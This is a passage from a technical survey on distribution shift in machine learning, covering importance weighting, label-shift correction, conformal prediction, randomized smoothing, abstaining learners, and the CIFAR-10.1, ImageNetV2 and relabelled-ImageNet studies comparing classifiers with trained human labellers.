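Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small images, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data the effect had nearly disappeared for most weights. For each weighting, nine networks voted on the label, and on a typical test image 82% of the differently weighted models agreed. Single networks that differed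 only in their random starting point agreed slightly less, at 78%. A language model trained to recognise paraphrases behaved the same way, but it took over 100 passes to settle, and developers normally stop after three or four. Removing training images of one class changed the predictions, and giving extra weight to the remaining images of that class did not reverse the change.

These experiments weighted whole classes, as the correction for label shift does, but the explanation covers any positive weights. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, training it with cross-entropy, the usual loss, gradually moves it towards the boundary with the widest margin, the one farthest from the nearest examples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that weights don't matter there because giving an example a weight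 of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies of a point don't move the widest-margin boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, developed the theory for deep networks.

The problem also affects DRO, which in effect reweights the examples throughout training to favour those with high losses. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, for linear models and very wide networks, a broad class of such methods produces models close to those from ordinary training. Penalising large parameter values (regularisation) prevented this only if the penalty was strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

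Wang and colleagues traced the failure to the loss function rather than the size of the network. When they used a loss that declines more slowly as correct answers become more confident, the weights kept their effect. Test accuracy was up to 9 percentage points higher than with weighted cross-entropy. In the simplified problem they analysed, overcorrecting helps, with a weight of about 1,000 for a class that is ten times too rare.

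Stopping early also helps when the loss is re-weighted. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With a re-weighted loss, the network had learned all four digits by step 70, whereas without re-weighting it only began to separate the two rare digits at step 183. In their mathematical model, training reaches the same final solution with or without re-weighting, so the benefit is temporary.

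Weighting held-out examples is still a valid way to estimate the error of a finished classifier, because the identity for err_Q(h) holds for any fixed h, whatever training method produced it.

### Recovering the class frequencies under label shift

Under label shift, the weight of an example depends only on its class, w(y) = q(y)/p(y). The target class frequencies q(y) are unknown, but the classifier's predictions on target data are enough to estimate them. Lipton, Wang and Smola developed this method for modern classifiers in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), and later learned that epidemiologists had published the same estimator in 1966.

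Because the inputs within each class stay the same, so do the rates at which the classifier confuses one class with another. For the diagnostic test with 90% accuracy on both sick and healthy people, if a share π of the population is sick, the share of positive results is

r = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), so π = (r − 0.1) / 0.8.

When 108 of 1,000 people test positive, r is 10.8% and π is 0.8/80, or 1%. Using r as the estimate of the disease's prevalence would overstate it more than tenfold.

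With more classes there is one such equation for each label the classifier can predict:

share of target inputs that get label i = Σ_j P(predict i | class j) q(j).

The probabilities P(predict i | class j) form the confusion matrix, which developers estimate on held-out source data. They then solve the equations for q(j). The matrix must be invertible, meaning that no class's mix of predictions equals a combination of the other classes' mixes. Every class in the target must also occur in the source.

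Developers who know q(y) can correct the classifier without retraining it, by adjusting its odds for the new class frequencies. When the share of sick people falls from half to 1%, the odds of disease after a positive result fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 99, which matches the 8% precision worked out earlier. Lipton and colleagues instead retrained their models with class weights, which lose their effect in long training.

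The method needs a lot of target data, because dividing by 0.8 enlarges the sampling error. With 1,000 people, the 95% interval for π runs from 0 to about 3.4%. With 100,000, it runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. A less accurate classifier enlarges the error further. If it were right for only 55% of each group, the divisor would be 0.1, and at 50% the divisor would be zero and the equation could not be solved for π.

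The error is more serious when P(x|y) changes as well. Suppose a new laboratory raises the false-positive rate from 10% to 12%, while 1% of people are still sick. Positive results rise to 12.8%, and the formula gives a prevalence of 3.5%. To check for this, Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the source inputs by the estimated w(y) and comparing them with the target inputs. If label shift holds, the two should match up to sampling error. A large mismatch rules out label shift, but a match is weaker evidence, since the comparison may miss the features that changed.

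### Sets of labels with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single one. The set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, called its coverage. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is bad, though the sets will be larger.

The simplest version needs n calibration examples that were not used in training. Each example gets a score that is high when its correct label is implausible according to the classifier, for example one minus the probability that the classifier gives to that label. If α is the permitted share of misses, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. The set for a new input contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. With 99 calibration examples and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set contains every label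 with a probability of at least 20%. A picture with 60% for "cat", 30% for "dog" and 10% for "fox" gets the set {cat, dog}.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration examples and the new example is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds only on average over inputs. By the subgroup bound, a 10% overall miss rate could mean that the sets always miss for a tenth of the inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, for numerical predictions, any method that guarantees coverage at almost every single input would need infinitely long intervals.

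Covariate shift breaks exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates this with two groups of inputs, one with lower scores than the other. If the lower-scoring group, such as easy daytime pictures, is more common in the calibration data than in the target data, the threshold is too low and the prediction sets are too small.

Tibshirani and colleagues repair this with the weights w(x). For a new input x, calibration example i counts as

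p_i = w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x))

instead of 1/(n + 1), and the threshold is the lowest score at which the running total of these shares reaches 1 − α. Coverage is then at least 1 − α on the target, given covariate shift, overlapping support and correct weights.

They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five input variables, aiming for 90% coverage. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, the unweighted method covered 90.2% of ordinary test points on average. When they resampled the test points to favour certain values of two variables, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting restored it to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. Coverage varied more from split to split than it had without the shift, entirely because the effective sample size was smaller.

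The weighted method can fail visibly, by returning a set that contains every possible label. This happens when the calibration shares add up to less than 1 − α, which makes the threshold infinite, as the algorithm in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows. If α = 0.1 and 99 calibration weights add up to 99, it happens for any new input with a weight above 11. Such a set is useless, but it does contain the true label. Wrong weights are more dangerous because the sets still look normal, and estimating weights is easier with five variables than with the thousands of pixels in a photograph. The coverage theorem in *KMM-CP* (2026), a more recent method, still assumes overlapping support.

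What if developers don't know the weights, or the labelling itself drifts? *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage without assuming any particular kind of shift. Developers fix a weight w_i between 0 and 1 for each calibration example in advance, perhaps lower for older data. In the notation of *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023),

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃_i TV(Z, Zⁱ), with w̃_i = w_i / (1 + Σ_j w_j).

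Here Z is the sequence of calibration examples followed by the new one, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with example i and the new one swapped. Under exchangeability, the swap doesn't change the distribution, so the loss of coverage is zero. Suppose 50 of 99 calibration examples are old, with a distance of 0.2 between Z and Zⁱ, and the other 49 are current, with a distance of 0. Equal weights give a loss of 50 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.1, so a nominal 90% becomes a guaranteed 80%. If each old example gets a weight of 0.1 and the current ones keep a weight of 1, the guarantee is about 88%.

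This bound is most useful for gradual drift, such as in sales or weather data. Developers can't compute the distances, so they can use the formula to choose sensible weights but not to work out their actual coverage. For a shift as large as going from photographs to cartoons, the distances can be close to 1, which leaves no useful guarantee.

### Certificates for small pixel changes

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee of "certified robustness" that is easy to mistake for protection against natural shift. It turns a classifier f into a new classifier g, which adds random noise to an input many times and returns the label that f gives most often:

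g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is highest.

The noise changes every pixel value independently, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If f gives the commonest label to a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, then g gives that same label to every image within a distance

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, r is about 0.5. No assumption about the attacker is necessary beyond the size of the change. Because developers estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, the certificate can be wrong, with a small probability that they choose.

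Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved this guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* and reached a certified top-1 accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for changes smaller than 0.5. This distance is small. A 224-by-224-pixel colour picture consists of 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Brightening all of them by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, moves the picture by √150,528 / 255, or about 1.5. Hardly anyone would notice this change, but it is three times the certified distance. Fog or a new camera angle moves a picture much further. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes certified regions of other shapes, but these also surround a particular input.

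The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is right. A smoothed classifier can give a scan from a new hospital the wrong label with a large certified distance. The 49% is an ID accuracy, so it can fall under distribution shift.

### Learners that may decline to answer

A classifier that may abstain can offer guarantees under shifts of any size. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) assume in their main result that a single rule from a known class of limited VC dimension correctly labels both source and target. Their algorithm receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and an adversary may have chosen the target inputs. It guarantees few wrong answers on the target and few abstentions on the source.

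For example, suppose the true rule labels numbers below some cut-off 1 and the rest 0. In the training data, the largest number labelled 1 is 0.49 and the smallest labelled 0 is 0.51. The cut-off must lie in this gap, so a classifier that abstains in the gap, answers 1 below it and answers 0 above it never makes a mistake on any target. If 1% of source inputs fall in the gap, its abstention rate on the source is 1%. Its rate on the target can be as high as 100%, but it can exceed the source rate by at most the total variation distance between the two input distributions.

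For slightly richer rules, the learner needs access to the target inputs. Suppose the true rule gives label 1 inside some interval and 0 outside, and every training example has label 0. The interval could be short and lie between any two neighbouring training examples, so a learner that must avoid every mistake would abstain on nearly every new input. The learner can use the target inputs to tell which gaps matter, because an interval that contains almost none of them can cause almost no errors. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues more generally that learning with arbitrary test inputs requires both the option to abstain and access to those inputs.

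The alternative is to accept or reject the target data as a whole. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), the learner checks the unlabelled target inputs and either certifies a low target error or rejects the data. It must accept when the source and target distributions are the same. In the example with a cut-off, it would measure the share of target inputs between 0.49 and 0.51. If the share is 1%, any cut-off in that gap has a target error of at most about 1%. If it is 60%, the learner rejects the data. A rejection means that the source data can't show whether the classifier would do well on the target, so the classifier may still be accurate.

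The paper gives efficient algorithms for halfspaces, intersections of halfspaces and decision trees if the source inputs follow a normal distribution or are evenly spread over all strings of +1 and −1. Photographs meet neither condition, and the 2026 hardness result of Klivans, Patel and colleagues for halfspaces suggests that such conditions are hard to drop. Stavropoulos's method works without a perfect shared rule, but its guarantee includes λ.

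## Building the same test set twice: CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2

Building the same test set a second time produces the mildest shift that researchers can study. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedures used to build two standard image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and ran existing classifiers on the old and new images. If the repetition had worked perfectly and the old scores were sound, the two accuracies would have agreed to within about a percentage point.

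The old scores were open to doubt because researchers had used the same test images for almost ten years, and had often chosen a network's design and training settings by looking at its test score. This breaks the condition that developers commit to a classifier before they see the test examples. CIFAR-10 seemed especially vulnerable to this problem because it is small enough for almost any research group to experiment with. If classifiers had become adapted to the particular test images, they would score lower on new ones.

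### Finding and filtering new images

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, and 10,000 of them form the test set. Its creators took the images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures sorted by search keyword, and paid students to pick out those that showed each class. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword, then took new images from the 250 most common keywords in the same proportions. Matching the keywords matters because some are unusual. The most common one for airplanes, for example, is "stealth bomber", so a random selection of airliners would have been a different test.

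One author took the role of the students and selected about 9,000 candidates, after looking at the existing CIFAR-10 images for each keyword. Another took the role of the researchers who had checked the students' work, and removed any unclear images. They kept 2,000 images, now known as CIFAR-10.1.

For ImageNet, they recreated the validation set, whose images come almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They searched Flickr for each of the 1,000 classes, mostly among photographs from the year after ImageNet's final release, in 2012. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might use a model trained on ImageNet, and so rank pictures higher if such models recognise them. The searches produced 208,145 candidate images.

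As with the original ImageNet, Mechanical Turk workers then picked out the pictures that contained the named class, this time from grids of 48. At least ten workers judged each picture. Every grid also included a few images from the original validation set, so that old and new pictures could be compared under the same conditions. Using these judgements, Recht and colleagues chose ten images per class, 10,000 in all, for ImageNetV2.

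They also reviewed every image by hand and replaced faulty ones over 33 rounds. At one point about half the "great white shark" pictures showed museum models or statues, more than in the original, so they replaced some with photos of live sharks. Such choices are subjective, but they can't have caused the drop in accuracy, because the review raised a standard network's accuracy by about four points. The team tested no classifiers on the new images until the sets were final, so no classifier influenced the selection.

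### Three sources of a drop

Let S be the old test set and S′ the new one, and let P and Q be the distributions behind them. If A is a classifier's accuracy, the drop splits into three parts:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(P)] + [A(P) − A(Q)] + [A(Q) − A(S′)].

- The adaptivity gap, A(S) − A(P), is the amount by which the old score overstates accuracy on the old distribution, for example because developers tuned the classifier on S.
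- The distribution gap, A(P) − A(Q), is the change in true accuracy between the two distributions.
- The generalisation gap, A(Q) − A(S′), is the sampling error of the new test set.

Suppose a network scores 78% on the old set and 67% on the new one. Nobody can observe its true accuracies on P and Q. They might be 76% and 66.5%, which would give gaps of 2, 9.5 and −0.5 points, or they might be 68% and 67%, in which case tuning would account for nearly all of the drop.

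The generalisation gap is easy to bound because the classifiers were developed independently of the new images. With 10,000 images, the gap is at most about one percentage point at 95% confidence and two points at 99.99%.

Separating the other two gaps requires comparing many classifiers. Newer networks come from more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so they should have larger adaptivity gaps. In the extreme case, their higher scores would come only from this tuning, and their accuracy on new images would stay the same or fall. A plot of new accuracy against old would flatten out towards the right.

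### The results

All 34 classifiers lost accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, by 2.9 to 15.4 points. On ImageNetV2, the 64 neural networks lost 10.3 to 13.6 points, which the paper summarises as 11% to 14%. The best ImageNet network also fell from 96% to 90% in top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose recorded label is among the model's first five guesses. The winning entries of the 2013 and 2014 ImageNet competitions had scored 89% and 93% on the original images, so the drop equals about five years of progress.

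Yet the ranking hardly changed. No classifier moved by more than four places out of 34 on CIFAR-10, or five out of 67 on ImageNet, where the full list includes three older methods that are not neural networks. New accuracy followed old accuracy closely enough for a straight line to describe it:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

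ResNet-152, a widely used network, classifies 78.3% of the original ImageNet test images correctly. For that accuracy, the second line predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% on ImageNetV2, and the measured accuracy was 67.0%. The table compares the lines' predictions with measured accuracies for several other classifiers.

| Classifier | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Prediction of the line |
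|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: random features (weakest tested) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 | 68.1% |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best tested) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 93.6% |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 42.5% |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 66.7% |
| ImageNet: PNASNet (best tested) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 71.8% |

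Both slopes are above 1, whereas heavy tuning to the old test sets would produce slopes below 1. From AlexNet in 2012 to PNASNet in 2018, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet images and by 28.2 on the new ones, so the progress was real. Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap causes most of the drop in accuracy on the new test sets.

They noted that the line would look the same if tuning had inflated every classifier's score by the same amount. Testing for that would require images that the original creators collected at the same time as the published ones and then kept hidden, and no such set is known for either benchmark.

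Two things might explain why so much reuse of the test sets did so little harm. Researchers may mostly build on changes that clearly improve the score, which would limit how much they can learn about individual test images. They may also test only a narrow range of classifiers, produced by similar training on the same data. The experiment gives little reason to prefer either explanation. Accuracy also dropped on a separate reconstruction of MNIST, the handwritten-digit benchmark, without signs of adaptation to the old test set.

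### Ruling out simpler explanations

CIFAR-10 networks take little compute to train, so Recht and colleagues used them to check other possible causes of the accuracy drop. About 800 of the 10,000 old test images were near-copies of training images, which makes the old test easier, but removing them would lower a typical score only from 93% to 92.4%. Tuning one network's training settings on the new images raised its accuracy on them from 85.3% to 85.8%. Adding half of CIFAR-10.1 to the training data raised accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to at most 85.4%. A network trained to resist adversarial perturbations lost about as much accuracy as other classifiers with the same score on the old test.

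The researchers also trained networks to tell old test images from new ones. The best was right 53.1% of the time (95% interval 49.6% to 56.6%), barely better than guessing. By the total variation bound, a distance of only 0.08 can lower a classifier's accuracy by 8 points, and at that distance even the best possible discriminator would be right only 54% of the time. Two sets of images can therefore be nearly indistinguishable and still differ enough to explain a typical network's drop in accuracy.

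Nine graduate students labelled the 5% of images in each CIFAR-10 test set that were hardest for classifiers, without knowing which set an image came from. On average, they scored 0.8 points higher on the new images. This suggests that the new images were harder for classifiers but not for humans, though the evidence is weak because the experiment included only 115 new images.

For ImageNet, the team moved the original validation images into the training data and tested a network on five held-out groups of training images. Its top-5 accuracy was about 92.6% on all five, compared with 92.5% on the validation images and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. Reshuffling existing data, a common way to check a test score, would not have revealed the drop.

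### Selection frequency

The most informative experiment examined how crowd workers filtered the images. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it as an example of its class. If ten workers are shown a picture labelled "throne" and seven select it, its selection frequency is 0.7. A low value can mean that the object is hard to recognise, that the class is ambiguous, or that the label is wrong. Workers often confused the class "nail", meaning the metal fastener, with fingernails.

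The original ImageNet team never published the exact majority that each class required, and in any case the workers of 2018 were different people. So Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new test set, all from the same Flickr pool and all checked by hand:

- MatchedFrequency copies the selection frequencies of the original images. For each class, the team sorted the original images into five bins by selection frequency and filled the same bins with new images in the same proportions. This is the version people usually mean by ImageNetV2.
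- Threshold0.7 contains images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7.
- TopImages contains the ten images with the highest selection frequency in each class.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy | Average change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original validation set | 0.71 | – | – |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
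| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

Choosing the easiest images raised scores slightly above those on the original test set. Top-1 accuracy varies by 14 points between versions of the new test set, about the same as the gap between the best and worst networks, excluding AlexNet and two small networks of similar accuracy. A 14-point difference between two published scores could therefore come from a better network or from stricter filtering of the test images.

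Harder images could also explain why the results fall so neatly along a line. In a simple model that Recht and colleagues offer as an illustration, every classifier has a skill s and every image a difficulty. Difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A classifier is right about an image of difficulty τ with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Averaging over all images gives

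accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

Applying Φ⁻¹ to the accuracy gives a quantity that increases linearly with skill. On this "probit" scale, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If the new images differ from the old ones only in being harder on average, every classifier's score on this scale falls by the same amount.

The CIFAR-10 results come close to this. On the probit scale, the weakest classifier, which lost 15.4 points of accuracy, falls by 0.50, and the best, which lost 2.9 points, falls by 0.45. The paper describes better classifiers as more robust because their accuracy drops less, but much of that advantage disappears on the probit scale. Their accuracy drops less mostly because few images are difficult enough to be near the limit of what they can classify correctly.

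### A bias in the matching

In the table of ImageNetV2 versions, the networks did about as well on the original images, which had an average selection frequency of 0.71, as on new images with an average near 0.9. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of this discrepancy to noise. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would select an image, so matching two sets on these estimates does not match them on the true values.

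An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose photographs are either clear or unclear, and a panel of workers gives a high rating to 90% of clear photographs and 10% of unclear ones. The original test set has 1,000 photographs, 800 of them clear. The Flickr pool has 10,000, but only 2,000 are clear because nobody has filtered it yet.

In the original set, 740 photographs get a high rating, of which 720 are clear and 20 are unclear. To match this, the replicators draw 740 highly rated and 260 poorly rated photographs from the pool. But 800 of the pool's 2,600 highly rated photographs are unclear and were rated too generously. So about 31% of the highly rated photographs in the new set are unclear, compared with under 3% in the original.

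| | Original set | Matched new set |
|---|---|---|
| High ratings used for the matching | 740 | 740 |
| Photographs that are really clear | 800 | 519 |
| High ratings expected from a second panel | 740 | 515 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that gets 90% of clear and 50% of unclear photographs right | 82% | 71% |

The classifier's accuracy falls by 11 points, although it classifies each kind of photograph exactly as well as before. New ratings can reveal the problem, but the first ratings can't, because the replicators used those to make the two test sets agree.

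Using more workers per image reduces the bias but never fully removes it. In a simplified model that Engstrom and colleagues solved exactly, the matched set is a mixture of images like the originals and images like the unfiltered pool. For one typical choice of settings, the share that resembles the originals is n/(n + 4) with n workers, which gives 71% with ten workers and 91% with 40.

They then measured the real selection frequencies again by showing each image from ImageNetV2 and a sample of the original validation set to 40 workers. The averages were 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. In the 2019 measurements, the new images had been slightly ahead, 73% to 71%. Both averages rose, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and admitted only workers with a good record. Those changes are unlikely to have reversed the order, because the workers couldn't tell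 which set an image came from.

The 2019 data also show traces of the bias. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the ten judgements for each image and held back the rest. The new images had the same average as the originals, 0.71, on the judgements used for matching, but only 0.69 on those held back. Matching with five workers instead of ten also widened the drop in accuracy from about 12 points to 14, as expected if noise were partly responsible.

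To find out how much of the drop was due to the bias, they used importance weighting with a single feature, reweighting the ImageNetV2 images so that their selection frequencies matched those of the original set. When they used the new 40-worker frequencies without correction, the average drop fell from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those frequencies are still somewhat noisy, so a smaller version of the same bias remains. A standard correction, which recomputes the result with one worker left out at a time and extrapolates from the change, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. Modelling the noise explicitly, with a fitted curve for the true frequencies, reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

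Even the last figure may be too high. The calculation assumes that workers differ only by chance, but some select images more readily than others. The original images also passed two rounds of judgement by workers, one around 2010 and one in 2018, while the new images passed only the second. The remainder could also include another real difference in distribution, or some adaptation to the old test set.

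### What each account implies

Recht and colleagues interpret the drop as a weakness of the classifiers, which fail on correctly labelled images only slightly harder than those in the old test set. Engstrom and colleagues attribute about 8 of the 12 points to the new set being harder than its makers intended. The best estimate is that a network from 2018 would lose three or four points on new photographs as clear as the old ones.

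But the correction doesn't change the networks' accuracy on ImageNetV2 itself, which is 12 points lower than on the original test set. Both teams also found that accuracy depends strongly on selection frequency. In ordinary use nobody removes the unclear photographs first, so this dependence matters more to a user than whether the replication was exact. The dependence is less the classifiers' fault if people also struggle with these images, or if the recorded label isn't the only right answer. Later researchers examined these possibilities by testing trained humans and relabelling both sets.

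The correction does weaken one argument against test-set adaptation. Within the same analysis, it lowers the slope of the ImageNet line from 1.13 to 1.01, give or take 0.09. A one-point gain on the old images then corresponds to a gain of about one point on the new ones, which still rules out the possibility that years of apparent progress were an illusion.

This correction doesn't apply to the drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.1, because its makers selected the images themselves and never matched selection frequencies. Two people's judgement of which pictures were clear may have introduced some other difference, but the small test with graduate students found no sign of one.

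### Current models

The best scores on ImageNetV2 are now higher than any network in the 2019 experiment achieved on the original images. HyperAI's leaderboard *Image Classification On Imagenet V2* lists 84.0% for MAWS, a network with 6.5 billion parameters. That is 12 points above the best ImageNetV2 result of 2019. Codesota's *ImageNet-V2* also has a top score of 84%, for a version of Microsoft's Swin Transformer V2. The site labels the benchmark saturated, but this is hard to judge from the two results it lists. Such leaderboards depend on which scores developers publish, so stronger models may well exist.

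Models have almost no room to improve on the original CIFAR-10. *DINOv3* (2025) reports accuracies of 99.3% to 99.6% for three general-purpose image networks with a simple classifier on top, which means at most 70 mistakes on the 10,000 test images.

Models have more room to improve on ImageNetV2, but a perfect score may not be a sensible goal. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, judged about 12% of the original ImageNet validation labels to be wrong. They add that structural problems, such as overlapping classes, occur at a similar rate in ImageNetV2 because its makers followed the original procedure so closely.

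## Relabelled ImageNet: trained humans compared with classifiers

Top-1 accuracy counts a correct label as an error if it isn't the one recorded for the image. To separate these cases from real mistakes, several groups of researchers relabelled ImageNet, listing every label that fits each picture. One group also labelled images from the original dataset and ImageNetV2 themselves, to find out whether the newer images are harder for people too.

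### Why one label misleads

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the workers who checked ImageNet's labels didn't know what the other classes were, so they couldn't notice when another label fitted better.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, describe problems with ImageNet's labels. Many pictures show several objects. One labelled "picket fence" has a groom, a gown and a bow tie, all ImageNet classes, in front of the fence. Classes also overlap. "Tusker" means any animal with visible tusks, so a picture of an African elephant with tusks has two correct labels. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, found pairs of classes that nobody could tell apart, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Some pictures are also ambiguous, such as a stretch of water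 that could be a lake or the sea.

Other labels are wrong. For Luccioni and Rolnick's *Bugs in the Data*, ecologists checked 13,450 validation images of wild animals and found 12% mislabelled, with over 90% wrong in some classes.

Top-5 accuracy was meant to help with images that contain several objects, but it makes images of a single object too easy. ImageNet has five turtle classes, so a classifier that recognises a turtle can list all five and always be marked correct. Multi-label accuracy allows only one answer per image and counts it as correct if it matches any of the labels judged correct.

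Relabelling doesn't alter a classifier's answers, so its score can change only on images whose set of correct labels changed:

new accuracy − old accuracy = share of answers that become right − share of answers that become wrong.

Suppose researchers relabel 10,000 images. They add labels to 2,000, and 500 of the classifier's answers become right because it had named one of the added objects. They also replace the labels on another 500 images, which, unlike adding labels, can make right answers wrong. The classifier had given the old label on 300 of these, which become wrong, and the new label on 100, which become right. In total, 600 answers become right and 300 become wrong, so accuracy rises by 3 percentage points.

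The same arithmetic applies to the drop between two test sets:

new drop = old drop + gain on the original set − gain on ImageNetV2.

If multi-label scoring raises a network's accuracy by 8 points on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the drop in accuracy from the first to the second doesn't change. The drop shrinks only if the gain is larger on ImageNetV2.

### Early relabelling

Tsipras and colleagues had crowd workers relabel 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. Ten networks proposed candidate labels, one group of workers narrowed them down, and another group picked a label for each object and identified the main one. More than a fifth of the images contained objects from at least two classes. Networks' top-1 accuracy was about ten percentage points lower on these images, but the difference almost disappeared when the label of any object in the image counted as correct.

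Beyer and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set in the same year. They kept the original label where six networks all agreed with it, and sent the other 24,889 images to crowd workers. They discarded 3,163 images that ended up with no label, so their "reassessed labels", or ReaL, cover 46,837. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the networks they tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half, so recent progress looked smaller under the new labels.

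### Five trained labellers

Shankar and colleagues relabelled images from both test sets in the same way. In November 2018, three of them began with 40,683 images, 20,000 from the original validation set and 20,683 from the three versions of ImageNetV2. They collected the top predictions of 72 networks published from 2012 to 2018. Over three months, they marked each distinct prediction for each image as correct or incorrect, 182,597 in all. Of the original images, 18.2% had more than one correct label. The median network scored 8.9 percentage points higher on multi-label accuracy than on top-1 accuracy, but the ranking of the networks changed little.

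After a six-month break, the three reviewers and two newcomers trained for the test, using validation images that would not appear in it and no images from ImageNetV2. They practised with immediate feedback and drilled the groups they found hardest, such as terriers, monkeys and insects. They also asked a dog-show judge about difficult breeds and wrote a 400-page labelling guide.

The test consisted of 1,000 images from each set, shuffled together. The labellers could consult the guide and 100 training images per class. They spent a median of 26 seconds on an image, though some took up to 40 minutes, and the whole test took a median of 36 hours. All five then reviewed the answers, mixing in answers from networks. They weren't allowed to look up which answers they had given themselves.

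The table gives multi-label accuracy on the original images and then on ImageNetV2. FixRes, the best network, had trained on a billion Instagram pictures.

| | All images | Without dogs | Objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% → 75.7% | 84.9% → 76.8% | 82.5% → 72.8% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% → 88.3% | 94.1% → 89.3% | 92.3% → 86.7% |
| FixRes | 95.5% → 89.6% | 96.0% → 90.1% | 95.0% → 89.1% |
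| Human A | 91.9% → 91.1% | 94.2% → 93.4% | 97.0% → 96.7% |
| Human B | 94.7% → 93.9% | 96.9% → 96.0% | 98.3% → 97.8% |
| Human C | 96.2% → 96.7% | 98.4% → 98.6% | 99.1% → 99.8% |
| Human D | 95.7% → 94.8% | 97.3% → 96.6% | 98.8% → 98.4% |
| Human E | 97.3% → 96.5% | 98.7% → 97.3% | 98.8% → 97.0% |

FixRes did better than two of the five people on the original images but worse than all five on ImageNetV2. Its multi-label accuracy fell by 5.9 points, while no person's accuracy fell by as much as one point. Across all the networks, the drop was 5 to 8 points.

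Human A started 3.6 points below FixRes but lost only 0.8 points, so the humans' stability isn't due only to high scores leaving little room to fall. If Human A had fallen as far as FixRes on the probit scale, which adjusts for different starting points, the score on ImageNetV2 would have been about 83% instead of 91.1%.

People did best on the 590 classes of objects, averaging 98.4% on the original images and 97.9% on ImageNetV2. FixRes made about five times as many mistakes as they did on the objects in ImageNetV2. Human E's accuracy on objects fell by 1.8 points on ImageNetV2, but this part of the test has only about 590 images from each set. People made more mistakes on animals, especially dogs. Leaving out the 118 dog classes raised the humans' average score by almost two points and FixRes's score by half a point.

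The people's mistakes hardly overlapped with the networks'. All five people got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks got the same 27 wrong, and 19 of those showed objects, including a cup and a nail. Only two images were in both groups, and both contained dogs.

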